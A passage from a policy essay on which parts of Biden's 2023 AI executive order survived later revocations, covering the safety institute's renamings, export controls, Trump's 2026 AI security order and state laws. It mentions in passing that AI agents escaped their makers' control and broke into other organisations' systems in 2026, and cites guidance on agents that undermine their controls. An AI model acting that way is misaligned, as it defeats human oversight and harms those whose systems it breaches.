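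The signatories objected to the method and the quality of the research, but several supported the institute itself. Two months later three of the six, Haley Stevens, Jay Obernolte and Zoe Lofgren, asked for an extra $10 million to establish it (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024). Senators Todd Young, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Maria Cantwell had made the same request in January. Young, Heinrich and Rounds had Horizon fellows in their offices, and Cantwell chaired the Commerce Committee, which had hired one.

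The senators' request may not have been the work of those fellows, because Politico had also found a Horizon fellow at the House Science Committee, whose leaders challenged the grant plan. If fellows had steered their hosts towards whatever helped Open Philanthropy's grantees, the committee's leaders would have been unlikely to challenge it. The fellow there may have been too junior to stop them, or may have agreed with them.

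NIST's emails from October to December 2023 would show whether RAND or NIST proposed the partnership, and who suggested not holding a competition. Because NIST is a federal agency, researchers can already request the emails under the Freedom of Information Act.

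## What outlasted the 2025 revocations

Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, 448 days after Biden signed it. He did so through Executive Order 14148, which revoked dozens of Biden's orders and memoranda at once, according to the Congressional Research Service. Trump would probably have rescinded the AI order even without this mass revocation, since the Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal it. He had reason to keep that promise whether RAND had drafted all of section 4 or none of it, so the rescission is not evidence of who influenced the order in 2023. What happened to each part afterwards does help show whether anything that safety-funded people may have contributed still affects companies and agencies.

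Rescinding an executive order withdraws the president's instructions, but it doesn't undo work that agencies have finished or remove powers they hold under other laws. In March 2025, for example, two months after Trump rescinded Biden's AI order, the National Academies published the study of AI and biosecurity that Biden had ordered. Three days after the rescission, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, directing officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to drop or revise whatever conflicted with Trump's policy. Officials treated different parts of Biden's order very differently.

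### The reporting duty

On 26 January 2024, two days before the Commerce Department's first deadline under section 4.2, its Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. The reporting duty therefore operated at least once.

The bureau did not propose a permanent version until 11 September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). The rule would have required companies to report every quarter on what they had done in that quarter and what they planned for the next six months. A company that no longer met the criteria would have had to keep filing until it had sent seven quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed.

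The bureau's reasoning differed from the debate about catastrophic risk. It argued that makers of military equipment would soon build these models into their products, so the government had to know how many companies were developing them, how reliable the models were and how well their owners protected them. It wanted the same four kinds of red-teaming results that Biden had listed, partly to judge whether the defence industry needed investment to counter dangerous capabilities. The lawyers needed a justification that fitted the Defense Production Act, so the text is poor evidence of what worried the people who first proposed the duty.

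Commerce proposed the rule after the order had been in force for 317 of its 448 days. The comment period closed on 11 October, less than four weeks before the election. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, listed the rule as unfinished that November (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024), and Commerce had not issued a final version when Biden left office.

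Finishing the rule sooner might not have saved it. Commerce would normally have needed months to repeal a final rule, but it could have stopped enforcing the rule in the meantime. Congress can also cancel a recent rule by simple majority, and Republicans controlled both chambers from January 2025.

The January 2025 order ended the president's instruction to require the reports but left the underlying legal power in place. Commerce had relied on the Defense Production Act and on a delegation in Executive Order 13603, which Barack Obama signed in 2012. A later commerce secretary could send AI companies another compulsory survey without a new AI law, as long as Congress keeps the act in force.

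The threshold of 10^26 operations also survived, in the frontier laws of California and New York.

### The institute and its two new names

Rescinding Biden's order did not abolish the US AI Safety Institute, because the order had not created it. Its future was up to the next commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who kept it but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, dated 3 June 2025, he announced the new name and complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations".

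CAISI's work changed less than Lutnick's language. It would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for risks to national security, "such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Biden had demanded test results on four subjects, including biological weapons and hacking. Lutnick did not name the other two, self-replication and the use of software tools to influence events. He added tasks, including testing rival countries' models for backdoors, and told the centre to resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

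On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CAISI's name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The six tasks on its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, are almost word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

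An organisation can be weak even if its list of tasks stays the same. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Its director was fired within days of being hired in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. NIST's head now runs the centre on an acting basis. By August members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Two unnamed former officials told the news agency that the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally.

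The government has since returned to a subject that Lutnick left out, which is close to what AI safety researchers call loss of control. In October 2026 the centre, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for AI developers on agents that act without instructions and undermine the controls meant to restrain them, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The centre's staff may have kept an interest in the subject since 2024, but officials had plenty of reason to write the guidance even if nothing had carried over from the Biden years. AI agents had repeatedly escaped their makers' control in 2026, and NIST presented the guidance as carrying out a recommendation in Trump's own AI Action Plan of July 2025.

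The centre has outlived the order partly because companies like having it. Lutnick made it industry's main point of contact in the government, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give it more money. The institute's founders wanted a body that could test models, and the centre's survival shows that later officials and companies found one useful. They could have found it useful whoever had thought of it, so its survival is little evidence of who caused the institute to exist in 2023.

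Congress could make the centre harder to abolish. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### Federal use of AI, and synthetic DNA

In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, issued a memo on how federal agencies should use AI. Agencies had to appoint chief AI officers, publish lists of the AI systems they used, and test those that could affect people's rights or safety. In April 2025 Trump's budget office replaced the memo. The new one kept the chief AI officers, the lists, the testing before use and human oversight. It merged the rights and safety categories into one, "high-impact" AI, and dropped the old memo's emphasis on equity.

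The budget office's AI memo is one of the better-preserved parts of Biden's programme, mostly for legal reasons. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required the office to issue such guidance, so Trump's officials could rewrite the memo but could hardly do without one. In December 2020, Trump had also ordered agencies to list their uses of AI. RAND's critics have concentrated on section 4 of Biden's order, whereas the memo came from section 10. Nobody has offered evidence that people funded by AI-safety philanthropies wrote the memo.

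The DNA provisions are a closer test because they were in section 4. The White House science office published its framework for screening DNA orders in April 2024, and agencies were to make compliance a condition of research grants in 2025. Trump did not abandon the idea. His order of 5 May 2025 on the safety of biological research gave the science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework, a deadline it missed. His later AI Action Plan proposed requiring institutions that receive federal research money to buy from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and enforcing the requirement instead of relying on suppliers' own assurances.

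Trump's advisers therefore chose the same tool as Biden's, a condition on research grants, and wanted to use it more forcefully. If RAND proposed that tool in 2023, its idea outlasted Biden's order. But no public evidence shows that RAND did, and Trump's officials had their own motive. Many Republicans blamed risky laboratory research for the Covid-19 pandemic, and Trump's May order was mainly about restricting such research.

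### Chip controls

The diffusion rule did not depend on Executive Order 14110. Commerce issued it under export-control law and published it on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. The rule capped chip exports to most countries and restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, again using a threshold of 10^26 operations. On 13 May, two days before companies were due to start complying, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and meant to rescind it.

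The formal repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule has been slow. Commerce planned to rescind only "portions" of the rule and write a simpler one, according to an official agenda quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reported the planned replacement in September 2025. Commerce sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March. In July it was still promising an export plan for AI technology by the end of the year, according to MLex's *US Commerce hints at copper inclusions process, AI export control plan* (2026). Researchers who rely on official texts could conclude that the rule survived for well over a year, but Commerce never enforced its main requirements, and AGORA's *AI Diffusion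 Rule (US BIS)* (2025) more sensibly calls it "now defunct".

The October 2022 controls are still in force but weaker. In January 2026 Commerce stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for certain chips bound for China and Macau and began to judge applications case by case, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). By 11 May it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, according to Lau and colleagues. On 16 November it tightened the controls with an interim rule aimed at Chinese AI developers who rented restricted chips in data centres abroad.

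The table sums up the fate of each part.

| Part | Legal basis | Fate | Document that shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on models and clusters | President's order, using the Defense Production Act | Ended | Executive Order 14148; proposed rule of September 2024, never final |
| US AI Safety Institute | Commerce secretary's decision | Renamed twice, with narrower tasks | Lutnick's statement; NIST's page on CAISSI |
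| Memo on federal use of AI | President's order and a 2020 statute | Rewritten | Replacement memo of April 2025 |
| DNA screening | President's order and agencies' control of grants | Rewriting ordered | Trump's order of 5 May 2025 |
| Diffusion rule | Agency rule under export-control law | Ended in practice | Commerce's announcement of 13 May 2025 |
| Chip controls of October 2022 | Agency rules under export-control law | Kept, but loosened | Licensing rule of January 2026 |

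Political scientist Sharece Thrower studied executive orders issued between 1937 and 2013 and concluded in 2017 that their survival depends on both features fixed at signing and later political changes. Both mattered in 2025. The reporting duty depended only on the president's instruction, and a new president from the other party had campaigned against it, whereas a statute supported the memo on federal use.

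Legal form does not fully explain which provisions survived. The 2022 controls and the diffusion rule were the same kind of agency rule, but Commerce has kept the 2022 controls for four years and dropped the diffusion rule before it took effect. The 2022 controls had bipartisan support and restricted sales to a rival, while the diffusion rule would have limited Nvidia's sales to dozens of friendly countries. Commerce could also drop the diffusion rule before exporters had reorganised their business around it.

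### The partial return of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, 498 days after rescinding Biden's order, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI and cybersecurity. The order directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme through which developers could give the government early access to their most capable models. Trump had planned to sign it on 21 May in front of technology executives but cancelled that day. He told reporters he was unwilling to do anything that might "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead over China (O'Brien 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order*).

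The May draft was already voluntary when the ceremony was cancelled. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found only one substantive difference between the two versions, a cut in the access period from 90 days to 30.

Four things could have produced the order, and they explain different parts of it. Anthropic's Mythos model best explains the timing. In April the company announced that Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and gave access only to selected partners. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called an urgent meeting with the heads of large banks. OpenAI soon released a similar model to a limited group. Within two months the president, who had spent a year removing AI rules, had signed an order on frontier models, and it is hard to think of another reason for him to do so that spring.

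Officials with security concerns are probably the reason the order's subject is narrow. Trump's order has the NSA director decide which models it covers, based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* interprets the 30-day window as a likely compromise between officials worried about national security and others sympathetic to the industry. No public drafts or memos confirm this, and the two groups may not have been so clearly divided.

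The review window was shortened because companies objected. Industry representatives argued that a longer review would delay their products, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, and Trump repeated their concern on 21 May. The scheme was already voluntary in the May draft, so their objections to that draft cannot explain why it is voluntary. Officials had settled that earlier, after the industry and others in the White House resisted suggestions of mandatory sharing.

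The fourth cause is the testing CAISI was already doing. By June 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let it test their models for national security risks before release. CSIS therefore described the order as largely extending existing practice to more agencies, and doubted that it would change how companies deal with the government. These agreements made voluntary access the obvious mechanism, but they don't explain why Trump acted in June.

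### Inheritance or the same answer twice

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has almost none of the distinctive features of section 4.2. Some of them would probably reappear if the 2023 drafters had a lasting influence on it.

| Feature | Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 | Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 |
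|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Which models | Those above a published compute threshold | Those above a cyber-capability threshold, set with a classified test |
| What the government gets | Written reports, including test results | Access to the model for up to 30 days |
| Risks covered | Biological weapons, hacking, influence through software tools, self-replication | Hacking |
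| Lead agencies | Commerce | Treasury, the NSA and CISA |
| Computing clusters | Owners report them | Not covered |

The order most closely resembles what companies were doing in 2026. It gives the government access to a model before "other trusted partners", and developers may consult the government about who those partners should be. Anthropic had already released Mythos to selected partners first. Davis Wright Tremaine also noticed that the order's clearinghouse for software flaws resembles Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving those partners access. Anthropic prompted the order by building a model that frightened officials, which is different from advising them on a clause, and it was in a legal dispute with the administration over a Pentagon contract at the time. Critics who see Anthropic as part of the safety network might still count the resemblance as influence.

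Licensing is one idea that came back without its earlier advocates. After Mythos, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Alstott had proposed licensing to congressional staff three years earlier. Hassett, an economist and longtime Trump adviser, may have heard of such proposals, but drug approval is a familiar comparison that anyone who thought a new product might be dangerous could have made. Trump ruled out mandatory licensing in the final text.

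If these staff and advisers had a lasting influence, it was most plausibly through the institute. Without Executive Order 14110, Trump would very probably still have issued an order after Mythos. Without an American institute, he could still have asked companies for early access, but he would have had no standing agreements to build on and fewer civil servants who had tested such models. The scheme would probably have depended even more on the NSA. People like Paul Christiano, who designed the institute's tests, are therefore more likely to have affected the 2026 order than whoever drafted the reporting duty.

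Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, welcomed the order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". He was partly right. Trump's officials had dismantled a compulsory reporting duty with a public threshold, but they have not restored it, and they never dismantled the testing agreements on which the new scheme could build.

The administration finished the scheme in early August 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House had not published it as of 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported, and a fuller comparison needs its text. If the scheme reuses the terms of the 2024 agreements between the institute and the companies, that would be good evidence that the institute's work carried over, but if it follows the companies'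 own programmes for trusted partners, the institute's influence was probably small.

Besides relying on voluntary cooperation, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. That was a stronger step than any Biden took against a particular model under his order. Officials who are alarmed enough can evidently act without a reporting duty, so the amount of Biden's text that survives is a poor measure of the government's concern about frontier models.

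### Promises, again

Trump also adopted Biden's method of obtaining voluntary commitments from companies. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and unauthorised access, to have an internal team and an outside auditor check those controls, and to give a committee of independent directors oversight. Crowell & Moring compares the accord with the commitments Biden obtained in July and September 2023.

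The 2026 promises go further on auditing, which state legislators and safety groups had wanted for years. The companies later agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The advocates may have made audits a familiar idea, but the companies had other reasons to agree. Their agents had broken into other organisations' systems over the preceding summer, and several of their chief executives had called for outside checks.

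Biden made some of the companies' promises to him mandatory within about three months. Trump has not, and the accord says only that it may make sense to put its steps into law "over time". On 10 November, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers of the most capable models to give the NSA access before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the agency would have 30 days to evaluate a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. That is closer to the licensing Alstott wanted than anything Biden ordered. If Congress passed the bill, it would be more durable than either executive order because a later president could not revoke it with a signature.

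### State laws under pressure

Trump could not revoke state statutes as he had revoked Biden's order, so he tried to weaken them through Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The commerce secretary had 90 days to list the "onerous" ones, and states with listed laws would lose access to some federal broadband money. Trump also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules, and told two of his advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress.

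The order names only one state law, Colorado's, which Trump accused of forcing AI models to give false answers to avoid discriminating. California's SB 53 is still exposed, because Trump wanted the list to include laws that compel developers to disclose or report information in ways that violate the First Amendment, and SB 53 consists largely of disclosure and reporting duties. He exempted child protection, data centres and states' own use of AI from the preemption proposal, but not frontier safety.

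A year later, SB 53 is still in force, but Colorado has rewritten its law. The Colorado act, passed in 2024, aimed to stop AI systems from discriminating in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Consumer and civil-rights advocates have long been concerned about such discrimination, but it has never been a priority for AI safety funders. Governor Jared Polis signed the act while asking legislators to improve it. They postponed its main duties until June 2026, then rewrote the act in May, so the original version never applied to anyone.

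Comparing the two laws doesn't show that safety-funded advocates write more durable ones, because the laws reached very different groups. Colorado's covered any business that used AI for important decisions, including employers and lenders otherwise unconnected to the technology, and all of them had a reason to lobby. SB 53's main duties fall on a few developers with revenue above $500 million, some of which already did most of what it requires. Its opponents also won their biggest concessions before Newsom signed it, while Colorado's opponents won theirs after their law was signed.

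Trump's order does not fully explain Colorado's retreat either, because Polis and business groups had wanted changes since 2024 and legislators had postponed the act before Trump criticised it. Federal pressure may have strengthened the case for changes. Letters or testimony from spring 2026 that cited the threat of losing broadband money would be evidence that it did.

SB 53 has also had less time to fail than Executive Order 14110 had. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and will not have been in force as long as the order was until 25 March 2027.
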